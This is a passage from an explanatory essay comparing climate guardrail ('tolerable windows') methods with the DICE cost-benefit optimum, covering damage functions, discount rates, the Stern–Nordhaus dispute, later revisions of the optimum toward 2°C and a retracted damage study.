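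The limit on the speed of warming has a weaker basis. The WBGU called its assumptions about damage an "educated guess", especially the link between warming of 0.2°C a decade and damage of 5% of output. Its second argument, from ecology, points to a stricter limit, because ecosystems were thought to have trouble adapting to more than 0.1°C a decade. The council doubled that figure. Petschel-Held and colleagues later found no admissible path at 0.1°C a decade. That result also depended on their limit of 2% a year on emission changes, which they chose only for illustration, but they found that the limit on the speed of warming had a stronger effect on which paths were admissible.

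Some guardrails have a firmer basis than others. If an ocean current collapses beyond a certain point, that point is a natural threshold. A minimum daily calorie intake is partly a convention, but it has a physical reason behind it. Guardrails are hardest to justify for harms that grow steadily, such as the spread of malaria, and for the cost of climate policy itself.

The exact numbers are therefore arbitrary, which limits what we can conclude from an empty window. The 1999 result showed that a few chosen numbers were incompatible, not that safe climate policy was impossible. But cost-benefit analysis has the same problem. At 3°C of warming, the damage estimates from Nordhaus's function and the one Hänsel and colleagues used differ by a factor of three. In a tolerable window, the disputed choices are at least easy to find, and anyone can change one and repeat the calculation.

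### The climate has left the 1995 window

Hadi Dowlatabadi, another climate policy researcher, objected that natural variability alone could break a guardrail. This is a problem for any limit on the speed of warming, since a single El Niño can warm the world by more than 0.1°C within a year. Estimates of human-induced warming filter out such swings, which largely avoids the problem.

By that measure, the world has broken the guardrail. Human-induced warming ran at 0.27°C a decade over 2016–2025, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.4°C, according to the 2026 indicators in Earth System Science Data. In 1995, the WBGU put the rate at about 0.07°C a decade. The permitted rate has also fallen, because the temperature is now within a degree of the upper limit. At 1.37°C of warming, the council's formula allows only about 0.16°C a decade, so even the low end of the measured range is too fast.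 Part of the recent speed comes from cleaner air, which has fewer of the polluting particles that reflect sunlight, but the guardrail applies to warming from any cause.

The method can't guide policy once the climate is outside the window, because every future path has already broken a guardrail and the formal rule doesn't distinguish a small violation from a large one. In practice, researchers have dropped the limit that couldn't be met. Kvale and colleagues found in 2012 that warming early in the century was already too fast for any carbon dioxide policy to meet the 0.2°C guardrail, and they left that guardrail out of the rest of their analysis.

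### The inverse method in 2025

In 2025, two groups of researchers returned to the inverse method. In *Spaces of anthropogenic CO2 emissions compatible with climate boundaries*, Bossy, Ciais and colleagues (2025) generated about 15,000 future paths of temperature and carbon dioxide and calculated the emissions that would produce them. They repeated this for 1,500 versions of their climate model, each consistent with past observations. All the temperature paths stay below 2°C and eventually settle at 1.5°C. The other three guardrails limit ocean acidity, the speed of sea level rise and the loss of Arctic summer sea ice.

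Their main measure is the safety level, the share of the 1,500 model versions in which at least one path respects the guardrails. If emissions peak in 2030 and reach net zero in 2050 or later, the safety level is 80% for the 2°C limit alone and 35% for all four guardrails together. Most of that drop comes from the sea ice guardrail, which has a safety level of 37% by itself.

These figures assume that the world can remove up to 10 GtC a year from the air, almost as much carbon as fossil fuels and industry now release. Without removal, the safety level for 2°C is 11%, even with a peak in 2025.

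A safety level of 80% means that the window contains at least one path in 80% of the model versions, but the path can differ from version to version. Governments have to choose a path without knowing which version is closest to the real climate, so the chance of success with any single path may be considerably lower than 80%. Bossy and colleagues also deliberately leave out economic and social limits, which would shrink the window further.

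Using several guardrails does make it easier to see the limits of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. If emissions peak only in 2035, adding this cooling would raise the safety level for all four guardrails from 1% to 63%. But the cooling, like cutting methane, does almost nothing about ocean acidity, so with a temperature guardrail alone it would look like a much better substitute for cutting emissions than it is.

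Pfleiderer, Frölicher and colleagues (2025), in *Reversal of the impact chain for actionable climate information*, start from local dangers instead of global averages. They estimate how tightly carbon dioxide emissions would have to be limited to avoid critical levels of heat-related health risk in Berlin, fire weather in Portugal and glacier loss in the high mountains of Asia. This partly answers the objection that climate limits are arbitrary, because Berliners can judge a limit on dangerous heat in their city more easily than a limit on average global temperature. Berliners still have to decide how much heat is too much, which the paper treats as a value judgment. A limit that protects Berlin may also be too loose to save the glaciers, and local limits depend on regional climate projections, which are less certain than global ones.

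## The cost-benefit optimum and how DICE calculates it

The tolerable windows approach starts from outcomes that people refuse to accept. DICE weighs every degree of warming against the cost of preventing it, so it rules out no outcome in advance. Nordhaus developed the current version, DICE-2023, with Lint Barrage, an economist at ETH Zurich. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* presented a trial version as a working paper (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023). The final version, published as a journal article under the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024), treats discounting differently and has slightly different results.

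### Welfare and output

The model moves in five-year steps from 2020. The quantity to maximize is total welfare, W:

W = Σ L(t) × U(c(t)) × Π(t), where U(c) = c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)

Here L(t) is world population in period t, c(t) is average consumption per person, U converts consumption into well-being, and Π(t) is a discount factor that gives later periods less weight. In principle, consumption includes health, leisure and the natural environment as well as the things people buy. φ, called the elasticity of marginal utility, determines how fast an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. In the working paper φ is 1.5, so an extra dollar is worth about 35% as much to someone who is twice as rich.

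People can consume only what the economy produces, and climate change reduces that in two ways:

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × Y

Y is gross output, which depends on capital, labor and technology. Ω is the share lost to warming and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions. The remaining output, Q, goes to consumption or to investment in new capital. Cutting emissions is also a kind of investment, since a higher Λ means less consumption now and a lower Ω later.

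### The damage function

The loss from warming depends on the temperature rise T alone:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

The coefficient appears only in the working paper, but it matches the losses in the final article, which are 3.1% of output at 3°C and 7.0% at 4.5°C. Barrage and Nordhaus built the 3.1% from three parts:

- 1.6% comes from a survey of published damage studies. The equivalent figure for DICE-2016 was 1.2%.
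- 1.0% comes from a separate study of tipping points.
- 0.5% is their own judgment of what the other two parts miss.

The surveyed studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The judgmental adjustment of half a percent has to cover all of these, apart from whatever the tipping-point study includes, as well as general uncertainty and research too recent for the survey. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the one in DICE-2016. But it is only about 50% higher than the 0.00227 Nordhaus used in his 2018 paper.

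Because T is squared, each degree of warming adds more to the loss than the one before. Going from 2°C to 3°C adds 1.7 percentage points, and going from 3°C to 4°C adds 2.4. The loss rises smoothly, without jumps. It also doesn't depend on how long the temperature has been high or how fast it rose, so 2°C does the same damage whether the world gets there in 50 years or 500. DICE therefore has no counterpart to the WBGU's guardrail on the speed of warming.

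Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the function for warming of up to 4°C and write that it is not well suited to anything higher. Their working paper puts a "warning label" on the equation because evidence beyond that point is very limited and the formula does not reflect possible thresholds. Using it outside the intended range can produce results that no evidence supports. At 6°C, for example, it gives a loss of 12.5% of output. The working paper also projects that, under current policies, world output will grow from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100. Taking 12.5% off the later figure leaves $677 trillion, which would mean that world output after 6°C of warming was still more than five times its 2015 level.

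### The cost of cutting emissions

The abatement cost curve has a similar form:

Λ = θ₁ × μ^2.6

The control rate μ is the share of emissions that policy avoids, and θ₁ is the cost of avoiding all of them. That cost falls from 11% of world output in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100, as technology improves and the economy needs less carbon per dollar of output. The exponent of 2.6 (again from the working paper) makes the first cuts cheap and the last ones expensive, so avoiding half of all emissions costs only about a sixth as much as avoiding all of them.

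The price of the last tonne is the backstop price. A backstop technology is one that could replace all fossil fuels at a high cost, such as solar power, safe nuclear power or something not yet invented. Barrage and Nordhaus set its price at $515 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2050, the median from a comparison of detailed energy models, and acknowledge that this is high compared with some estimates for renewables or carbon capture.

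These assumptions are enough to work out a carbon price by hand. The cost curve has an exponent of 2.6, so its slope has an exponent of 1.6, and the cost of the last tonne avoided is the backstop price times μ^1.6. On the optimal path, the world avoids 39% of emissions in 2050, so the carbon price that year should be 515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114. The article gives $115.

The backstop gets cheaper by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that, whatever governments do. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus say there is overwhelming evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulation, but that the relationship is poorly understood and hard to model. If early cuts make later cuts cheaper, as they did with solar panels, leaving out this effect probably makes DICE too favorable to waiting.

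### The climate module

The climate module calculates how much emitted carbon stays in the air, then how much extra heat it traps, and then how fast the surface warms.

DICE-2023 differs most from earlier versions in the first step. Oceans and plants absorb a smaller share of carbon dioxide as emissions accumulate. In a comparison of large carbon-cycle models, about 30% of a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air a century later, compared with 70% for a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. Earlier versions of DICE used linear equations that could not reproduce this effect. Barrage and Nordhaus replaced them with a version of FAIR, a small model that climate scientists designed to capture it. FAIR's four carbon reservoirs are mathematical devices, not real parts of the ocean or land, and a factor slows their emptying as carbon builds up. The model still performs poorly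 for very large releases.

In the second step, each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3.93 watts of heat per square meter. In the third, that heat eventually warms the surface by 3°C, partly over a few years and partly over centuries. DICE-2023 measures warming from 1765, so its temperatures are slightly higher than those measured from the 1850–1900 average.

### What the program chooses

In each period, the program chooses how much output to invest and what share of emissions to avoid. This share, called the control rate, can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years. Before 2120 it can't exceed 100%, so the world can't take more carbon out of the air than it emits. The program adjusts its choices until no change would raise W, and the result is the cost-benefit optimum.

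In the final article, the optimal control rate rises from 5% in 2020 to 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100. Warming reaches 2.6°C in 2100, compared with 3.6°C under current policies, and damages that year equal 2.3% of output instead of 4.4%. The social cost of carbon on this path is $50 a tonne in 2020. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that the actual global average carbon price was about $6.

The optimal path is worth $120 trillion more than current policies in present value, slightly less than one year of world output. But Barrage and Nordhaus point out that the gain changes little near the optimum, and a path that stays below 2°C keeps about nine-tenths of it. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore move the optimum a long way, while missing it by a few tenths of a degree costs little, so it is odd to treat 2.6°C as a precise target.

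The 3.6°C comparison is also out of date, since the UN Environment Programme now expects up to 2.8°C of warming in 2100 under current policies. Much of the improvement attributed to optimal policy in DICE may already be under way, although the two projections use different assumptions about technology and future policy.

### The Ramsey rule

The discount rate has more influence on the optimum than almost anything else in the model. DICE uses a rule that goes back to the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

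r = ρ + φ × g

Here r is the discount rate on goods, ρ is the rate of pure time preference (how much less well-being counts for each year it lies in the future), and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year and φ is 1.5, an extra dollar loses about 3% of its value each year because people are getting richer.

In DICE-2016, ρ was 1.5%, φ was 1.45 and growth averaged about 1.9% a year, which gives a discount rate of about 4.25%. In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for φ and 1.3% for growth, which gives 1.4%. Consider a loss of $1 million a hundred years from now:

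- At 4.25%, it is worth 1,000,000 / 1.0425^100, or about $15,600 today.
- At 1.4%, it is worth 1,000,000 / 1.014^100, or about $249,000 today.

With Stern's rate, it therefore makes sense to spend about 16 times as much to prevent the same loss.

Because of the growth term, the model justifies a lower carbon price in a richer world, even if that world suffers more climate damage, since rich people will miss the money less. Nordhaus found in 2018 that if productivity grows quickly and climate policy stays weak, the world warms by 5.3°C by 2100 and the social cost of carbon is $27. If productivity grows slowly, warming is only 3.3°C but the social cost of carbon is $53. This reasoning holds only if people really are rich, so it fails if the damage itself makes them poor, which is the case that worries people most.

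### Stern against Nordhaus

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed more about what a discount rate is for than about arithmetic. Stern thought it should reflect how much weight future people ought to get. He saw no reason to value people's welfare less because they are born later, so he set ρ just above zero, to allow for the chance that humanity goes extinct. Economists call this ethical way of choosing the rate the prescriptive approach.

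Nordhaus takes the descriptive approach, which starts from the returns people actually earn on investments. In his Nobel lecture, *Climate Change: The Ultimate Challenge for Economics* (2018), he put these at around 5% a year once risk is included, and argued that spending on the climate must compete with other investments. A dollar that grows at 4.25% a year becomes $64 in a century. If spending that dollar on emission cuts would prevent only $10 of damage by then, future people would be better off with the $64.

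He also thought Stern's rate led to absurd results. In a 2007 article, he imagined a flaw in the climate system that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year forever, starting in 2200. With Stern's parameters, it would be worth giving up 56% of one year's world consumption now to remove the flaw, even though people in 2200 would be far richer than people today.

This example is a good reason to doubt a rate near zero over an unlimited future, but the descriptive approach also has a serious problem. With ρ at 1.5%, the welfare of someone alive in a hundred years counts for 23% as much as that of an equally rich person today. The only justification for this is the behavior of people now living, and the people who will bear the damage don't take part in today's markets. The $64 argument also works only if someone invests the dollar and passes the proceeds on to the people harmed, which no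 climate policy arranges.

Nordhaus ran DICE-2016 with discounting like Stern's and otherwise left it alone. Warming levelled off at about 2.5°C instead of reaching 3.5°C in 2100, and the social cost of carbon for 2015 rose from about $30 to $257. Runs of DICE-2023 with constant discount rates show the same pattern:

| Discount rate | Optimal warming in 2100 (2023 working paper) | Social cost of carbon for 2020 (2024 article) |
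|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0°C | $32 |
| 4% | 2.9°C | $49 |
| 3% | 2.6°C | $87 |
| 2% | 2.2°C | $176 |
| 1% | 1.85°C | $485 |

Other models respond in the same way. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds, in a statistical analysis, that raising pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the estimated social cost by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

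In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus lowered ρ to 1% because market interest rates had fallen, and the average discount rate to 2100 was 3.9%. In the final article, they instead start with a risk-free return of 2% and add a fraction of the extra return that investors demand for risky assets. They assume the full extra return is 5%. The fraction is the "climate beta", a measure of whether emission cuts pay off mainly when the economy is doing well. They set it at 0.5, so the near-term rate is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5%. This rate falls over time because future growth is uncertain.

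With a climate beta of 0, the same calculation would give 2%, and with a beta of 1 it would give 7%. Barrage and Nordhaus admit that the evidence for beta is thin. They also report that the Paris limit of 2°C passes a cost-benefit test in their model at a constant discount rate of 2%. The choice of beta alone can therefore determine whether the limit passes that test in DICE.

### How the optimum fell from 3.5°C to 2.6°C

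The optimum rose before it fell. According to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, it was 0.2°C higher in DICE-2016 than in DICE-2013. The version in Nordhaus's 2018 paper gave 3.5°C in 2100. A slightly altered version in his Nobel lecture still gave more than 3°C, a finding he called "much more controversial" than his others. The optimum was 2.7°C in the 2023 working paper and 2.6°C in the final article.

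Higher damages cannot explain the whole drop. In the Nobel lecture, Nordhaus tried a damage function 3.5 times as steep as his standard one, and the optimum still came out at about 3°C. DICE-2023 increased damages by much less. Barrage and Nordhaus also changed the discount rate and the climate module, and they let policy reduce methane and other greenhouse gases. Policy in earlier versions could cut only industrial carbon dioxide, so this last change makes low temperatures easier to reach. In the working paper, they left measuring each change's contribution to future research.

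They don't present 2.6°C as final either. Other modelers get lower results. For example, *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (Wijst, Bosello and colleagues, 2023) puts the optimum below 2°C under its central assumptions. The DICE optimum also fell by almost a degree between two versions of the model, so it may well change again.

### The argument for optimizing

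In his Nobel lecture, Nordhaus objected to fixed temperature targets because they are set without regard to the cost of reaching them. The world should hold warming to 1.5°C if doing so is easy, but if it requires deep cuts in living standards in poor countries, the policy would hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Governments cannot tell which is true without looking at the costs, so he concluded that they should balance costs against benefits.

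This is a good argument for looking at costs. To get from there to the claim that governments should aim for the optimum that DICE calculates, one needs four further premises:

1. Economists can put a reasonable price on every important harm.
2. People can agree on one welfare function for the whole world and all generations.
3. Damages rise smoothly with temperature.
4. Governments will carry out the policy everywhere and at the lowest cost.

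### Pricing the harms

The best-known critic of the first premise is Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), he argued that integrated assessment models are close to useless for policy analysis. His main complaint was that modelers had neither theory nor data to guide their choice of damage function, so they picked a convenient formula and adjusted it until the losses at 2 or 3°C looked plausible. Since modelers also choose the discount rate, they can obtain almost any carbon price. Pindyck thought the models were also harmful, because their equations give the impression of knowledge that nobody has.

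DICE-2023 is less arbitrary than that. Half of its estimated loss at 3°C comes from a survey of published studies, and Barrage and Nordhaus say which part is their own judgment. But *The mortality cost of carbon* notes that models of this kind still omit a significant portion of likely damages, despite recent advances in research on climate impacts. Damages in DICE also scale with projected output, and those projections have been no more reliable. The original DICE of 1992 projected world output of $109 trillion in 2100, while the current version projects $774 trillion. Barrage and Nordhaus call this record "a complete disaster", although part of the gap comes from a change in how they convert currencies.

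They reply to critics that no model replicates the real world, but a simple one can still make a trade-off clear. It keeps the accounts consistent, and anyone who dislikes an assumption can change it and run the model again. They also find that several models, including those behind the US government's estimates, give similar social costs of carbon when the discount rates match. This is some evidence that DICE is not an outlier, but it doesn't answer Pindyck's main worry, because the models could all leave out the same things.

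Pricing also faces a moral objection. Nordhaus accepts that people have firm grounds to object when a study puts a price on ill health or the drowning of an island culture. He answers that leaving a harm out of the calculation amounts to pricing it at zero, which is worse. He is right if the alternative is to ignore the islands. But a supporter of guardrails would take their loss out of the calculation in order to forbid it, which is different from counting it as zero.

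### Agreeing on a welfare function

Stern and Nordhaus, both careful economists, disagree widely about how much weight to give future generations. W does not depend on who bears the losses.

Nordhaus avoids the disagreement by inferring the parameters from markets instead of asking people to settle the ethics. In the working paper, he and Barrage say they don't argue that existing conditions or the distribution of income are socially desirable, just as a marine biologist doesn't judge the eating habits of whales.

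If the parameters only describe how people save and invest, as this defense holds, the model may predict what a well-functioning market would do, but it can't show that governments ought to accept 2.6°C of warming. Recommending the optimum as a goal requires claiming that W measures what is worth having, which raises the ethical questions about ρ and φ again. Barrage and Nordhaus now use the more accurate term "cost-benefit optimal" for their result, which earlier versions called just "optimal".

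### Smooth damages and catastrophes

The program compares each small increase in warming with a small saving in cost, which works well as long as damages don't jump suddenly as warming increases. Pindyck objected that the case for strict climate policy rests mostly on the chance of a catastrophe, about which the models provide almost no information. He suggested making rough estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, as people had to do for nuclear war during the Cold War. In 2019, the British economist and former financial regulator Adair Turner made a related complaint, calling Nordhaus's approach a misguided use of sophisticated modeling for a decision under extreme uncertainty.

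Nordhaus's damage estimates include an allowance for unlikely disasters, so he rejects the charge that he ignores catastrophes. He accepts that the optimal policy would be much stricter if damages rose sharply at around 2°C, but in 2018 he found no such jump in the published studies. He also told his Nobel audience that there was no serious evidence for "fat tails", meaning that extreme damages are much more likely than under a bell curve.

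Nordhaus tested the effect of uncertainty in the 2018 paper by running DICE with 3,125 combinations of five uncertain quantities, including productivity growth, the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide and the size of damages. Without new climate policy, the average social cost of carbon was about 15% higher than in the best-guess run. He concluded that uncertainty is a reason to strengthen policy now rather than wait.

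The 15% is probably too low. Nordhaus varied the steepness of the damage curve but kept the same smooth form in all 3,125 runs, so none of them contained a threshold. And a lack of evidence for extreme damages is not very reassuring when, as Barrage and Nordhaus write, there is hardly any evidence at all beyond 4°C. Pindyck's argument is stronger on this point. The optimum is most believable for moderate warming, and we can't use it to decide how much to pay to avoid the extreme cases.

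### Universal and efficient policy

The optimal path in DICE-2023 assumes that every country takes part from 2025, with the same carbon price everywhere. Nothing like this has happened, and in his Nobel lecture Nordhaus blamed free-riding for the failure of climate agreements to change the course of emissions. Suppose a country spends $100 on emission cuts that reduce global damages by $200, but receives only $20 of that benefit. The world gains, but the country loses $80, so it is better off letting others pay for cuts.

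The assumption of a single worldwide carbon price also affects the calculation. Nordhaus estimated that realistic participation and policies could roughly double the cost of a given cut in emissions. With costs that high, the best achievable path would be warmer than 2.6°C, whereas adding missing damages or catastrophes would lower the optimum. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their assumptions are highly optimistic and reply that the optimal path is a benchmark for judging real policies. It can serve that purpose, but it can't be used to determine what a single government should do when its neighbors have no carbon price.

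## How revised damages and discount rates move the optimum

DICE is public, so economists who doubted Nordhaus's 3.5°C optimum could replace the inputs they thought were wrong and rerun it. Hänsel and colleagues changed seven inputs of DICE-2016 and kept its structure. Most of their runs ended below 2°C. They noted that the Nobel committee had honored Nordhaus for his method, not for the policy that one set of inputs produced.

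### From 3.5°C to 2°C in DICE

Hänsel and colleagues began with the climate module. Nordhaus had fitted the old carbon cycle to very large total emissions, so at lower emissions it left too much carbon dioxide in the air. They replaced it with the carbon cycle from FAIR, which DICE-2023 later adopted, and adjusted the speed of warming to match larger climate models. The optimum fell to just under 3°C because the changes made low temperatures easier to reach. For most discount rates, the changes also reduced the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated harm from an extra ton of emissions, and delayed the end of emissions.

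They then replaced Nordhaus's damage function, which he had calibrated to a survey that counted some estimates more than once because later studies had repeated earlier numbers. Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner corrected for this in *Few and not so far between* (2017) and estimated a loss of 6.7% of output at 3°C, compared with Nordhaus's 2.1%. With Howard and Sterner's damage function, the optimum fell to 2.2°C.

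Hänsel and colleagues based their discount rate on a survey in which Moritz Drupp and others asked 173 experts for the two ethical parameters in the Ramsey rule. The median answers were 0.5% for pure time preference and 1 for the elasticity of marginal utility, both lower than Nordhaus's values. With the growth rate in DICE-2016, these values give a discount rate of about 2.4% instead of 4.25%.

Hänsel and colleagues combined the opinions of 173 experts into one policy in two ways. For the "median expert path", they ran the model once for each expert and took the middle result in every year. For the "median expert view", they took the middle value of each of the two parameters and ran the model once with that pair, which may not match any single expert's view. Warming in 2100 is 2.0°C under the median expert path and 1.7°C under the median expert view.

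| Inputs changed so far | Nordhaus's discounting | Median expert path | Median expert view |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5°C | 3.0°C | 2.4°C |
| Climate module and damages | 2.2°C | 2.0°C | 1.7°C |
| Also other greenhouse gases | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.5°C |
| Also carbon removal and speed limits | 2.0°C | 1.8°C | 1.4°C |

In the original model, switching from Nordhaus's discounting to the median expert view lowers the optimum by 1.1°C. With the model's climate and damage components already revised, the same switch lowers it by only 0.5°C. Each input's contribution to the drop from 3.5°C therefore depends on the order of the changes, so no single breakdown is correct.

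The remaining changes are smaller. Hänsel and colleagues replaced DICE-2016's high emissions of methane and other greenhouse gases with a lower path from a larger model's scenario, which already included strict climate policy. Their version of DICE still can't optimize these emissions, so they assumed this part of the drop instead of deriving it.

They also allowed net removal of carbon dioxide from 2050 on, more than a century earlier than in the original. That lowered the two median results by less than 0.1°C. In the model, removal mostly postponed emission cuts, which shifts the cost to later generations. Finally, they limited the speed of the transition, since the updated model would otherwise cut emissions implausibly fast. Until 2045, yearly emissions can fall by at most 2 billion tonnes more each year. This limit raised the optimum slightly.

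With all the changes in place, optimal warming in 2100 is below 2°C under 76% of the experts' views on discounting and below 1.5°C under 32%. The social cost of carbon for 2020 is $82 with Nordhaus's discounting and $208 with the median expert view, and it ranges from $17 to $520 across the middle 95% of views.

The 76% is a share of expert opinions, not the probability that 2°C is right. All 173 runs use the same damages, abatement costs and climate. Sterner and Drupp also co-wrote the 2020 study, so the two most important inputs came from the team's own earlier work. This is no reason to doubt the inputs, but another team could reasonably have chosen different ones.

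### Slower growth or lower output

In DICE, warming lowers each year's output, but it might instead slow economic growth. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains the difference using the example of a single hot year. The economy catches up afterwards if the heat affects only the level of output, but stays behind if the heat permanently affects growth.

Over decades, the difference is large. Suppose an economy would normally grow by 2% a year, and 3°C of warming cuts that growth by 0.6 percentage points, roughly the figure that *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses in a sensitivity test. After 50 years at 3°C, the economy would be about a quarter smaller than without the warming. Under the damage function in DICE-2023, it would be 3.1% smaller, however long the warming lasts.

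The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, who found in 2015 that economies grow fastest at an average temperature of about 13°C. They projected that unrestrained warming would lower world output per person by 23% in 2100. In *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, a critical comment on their paper, Barker says this loss is about nine times Nordhaus's estimate.

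Nicole Glanemann, Sven Willner and Anders Levermann put this relationship into DICE-2013 in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*. DICE calculates its own growth path, so they couldn't insert the relationship directly and instead adjusted the ordinary damage function repeatedly until the model, run without climate policy, reproduced the estimated losses. The optimum was 2°C. Across 1,000 resampled versions of the estimate, the median optimum was 2.1°C and the likely range 1.8 to 3°C.

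They argue that the result is stable because abatement costs rise steeply as the warming limit approaches today's temperature, especially if nobody can remove carbon dioxide from the air. Once damages are high enough to push the optimum close to today's temperature, still higher damages hardly lower it.

Suppose, as a toy example, that damages rise with the square of warming and that the cost of meeting a limit is inversely proportional to how far the limit is above 1.4°C. If the total cost is lowest at 3.4°C, tripling the damages at every level of warming moves that optimum to 2.7°C. Tripling them again moves it to 2.2°C. A third tripling, which makes damages 27 times as high as at the start, moves it to 1.9°C.

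This also explains why Glanemann and colleagues find a higher optimum when the climate responds more strongly to carbon dioxide. The optimum rises from 2°C to 2.4°C if doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 4°C of warming instead of 2.9°C. Each tonne does more harm, which alone would lower the optimum, but the barrier also moves to a higher temperature.

Steep costs explain why very high damages don't push the optimum far below 2°C, but low damages can still push it well above that.

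Hänsel and Glanemann's teams used different methods and both arrived at around 2°C, but much of this agreement may come from damage functions of similar size. In *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty*, van der Wijst, Hof and van Vuuren (2021) ran the same model with the growth-based damages that Glanemann and colleagues used and with a Howard and Sterner function that included catastrophic losses. The resulting optima differed by only about 3% on average.

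### Deaths and physical damage

In *The mortality cost of carbon*, Daniel Bressler changed DICE-2016 only by adding an estimate of deaths from heat and cold, based on a review of published studies. Deaths account for less than 5% of damages in the original model. With the added deaths, optimal warming fell from 3.5°C to 2.4°C, and the social cost of carbon rose from $37 to $258.

Bressler's result depends mainly on the shape of his mortality curve. Warming causes roughly 100,000 extra deaths a year up to about 2°C and more than four million a year at 4°C, which is a strong reason to avoid the higher temperatures. The estimate is very uncertain, since the social cost of carbon is $545 a tonne with high mortality and minus $69 with low mortality. A negative figure would mean that an extra tonne does more good than harm. The social cost of carbon also depends on the value placed on human life.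 Bressler values a year of life at four times average yearly consumption. Valuing it at one times consumption gives $135 a tonne, and sixteen times gives $789.

Bressler warns against treating 2.4°C as a definitive optimum, because he left the other known faults of DICE-2016 in place, and they matter a lot. On his optimal path, the world stops emitting carbon dioxide by 2050 and still warms by 2.4°C. With the median expert view in Hänsel and colleagues' model, the world stops emitting by 2065 and ends up at 1.4°C. The difference probably comes from the climate module, the treatment of other greenhouse gases and carbon removal, which Bressler left unchanged.

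Wijst and colleagues (2023) built damage functions from physical models of climate impacts and used them in three economic models of varying complexity. Their medium estimate is that the world loses 10 to 12% of output in 2100 if warming reaches 3°C, and about 2% if it stays well below 2°C. The benefits of climate policy are 1.5 to 3.9 times its cost. Wijst and colleagues couldn't include biodiversity losses, health or tipping points, so their optimum of below 2°C doesn't depend on the deaths that changed Bressler's optimum.

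### Damage estimates since 2024

Newer research has widened the range of damage estimates. In the highest prominent estimate, each degree of warming lowers world output by more than 20% in the long run. It comes from Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in revised form in 2026.

Earlier studies mostly compared countries in years when their own weather was unusually warm or cool, which cancels out anything that hits all countries at once. Bilal and Känzig measured this common effect using natural swings in average global temperature, such as those caused by El Niño and volcanic eruptions. In their data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, a temporary global shock, scaled to 1°C, lowers output per person by up to 14% after six years. When they apply the same method to each country's own temperature, a permanent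 rise of 1°C lowers output per person by only about 3%, and the estimate is not statistically significant.

They attribute the gap to extreme weather, because droughts, storms and heavy rain depend more on the state of the oceans and the whole atmosphere than on whether one country is having a warm year. Four kinds of extreme event account for about half of the effect they find. Their central estimate of the social cost of carbon is over $1,200 a tonne, with a 95% range of $399 to $2,015. If warming reaches 3°C by 2100, they expect output per person to be 53% lower than if temperatures stayed at their 2024 level.

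This is a serious challenge to the lower estimates, but it relies on little data. Each year provides only one global temperature, so a few recessions that happen to follow warm years could distort the result. Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, commodity prices and interest rates, and got similar results. They also have to assume that lasting warming has the same effects as past temperature swings, which were short, unexpected and much smaller. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* leaves the study out of its synthesis because such time-series methods make it harder to control for other factors that change over time.

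Researchers retracted another high estimate of climate damages on December 3, 2025. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had projected in *Nature* in April 2024 that climate change would cut world income by 19% within 26 years. A network of central banks and financial supervisors used their work to update its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*. The three researchers revised the paper after two published critiques, but the changes were more than *Nature* would accept as a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

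PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) describes the study's faults. Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 had been converted at the wrong exchange rates, which created a false jump in the country's output in 2000. The model also treated regions whose economies move together as independent evidence, so it understated the uncertainty. The study had projected a loss of 62% by 2100, about three times as much as similar studies, and Retraction Watch (2025) reports that leaving out Uzbekistan brought the estimate close to theirs.

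After correcting the data and adding statistical controls, Kotz and his colleagues still estimate a loss of 17% by mid-century, but the likely range has grown from 11–29% to 6–31%. This version had not been peer reviewed when they retracted the paper. Christof Schötz, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch that it still does not account for many strong correlations between distant regions with similar economies.

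The studies that put the optimum near 2°C all appeared before the retracted paper, so none of them depends on it. The retraction does affect later surveys. Howard and Sterner (2026), in *Methodology Matters*, updated their review to 105 estimates from 38 studies. Excluding catastrophes, they estimate that 3°C of warming reduces output by 3.2% without growth effects and by 9.2% with them. When they replace the retracted study with its critics' version, the growth effect roughly halves and is no longer statistically significant. By their formula, this lowers the 9.2% loss to about 6.3%.

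Adding catastrophes raises the range to 12.5–18.5%, but the evidence for this increase is weak because the margin of error on the catastrophe term is larger than the term itself.

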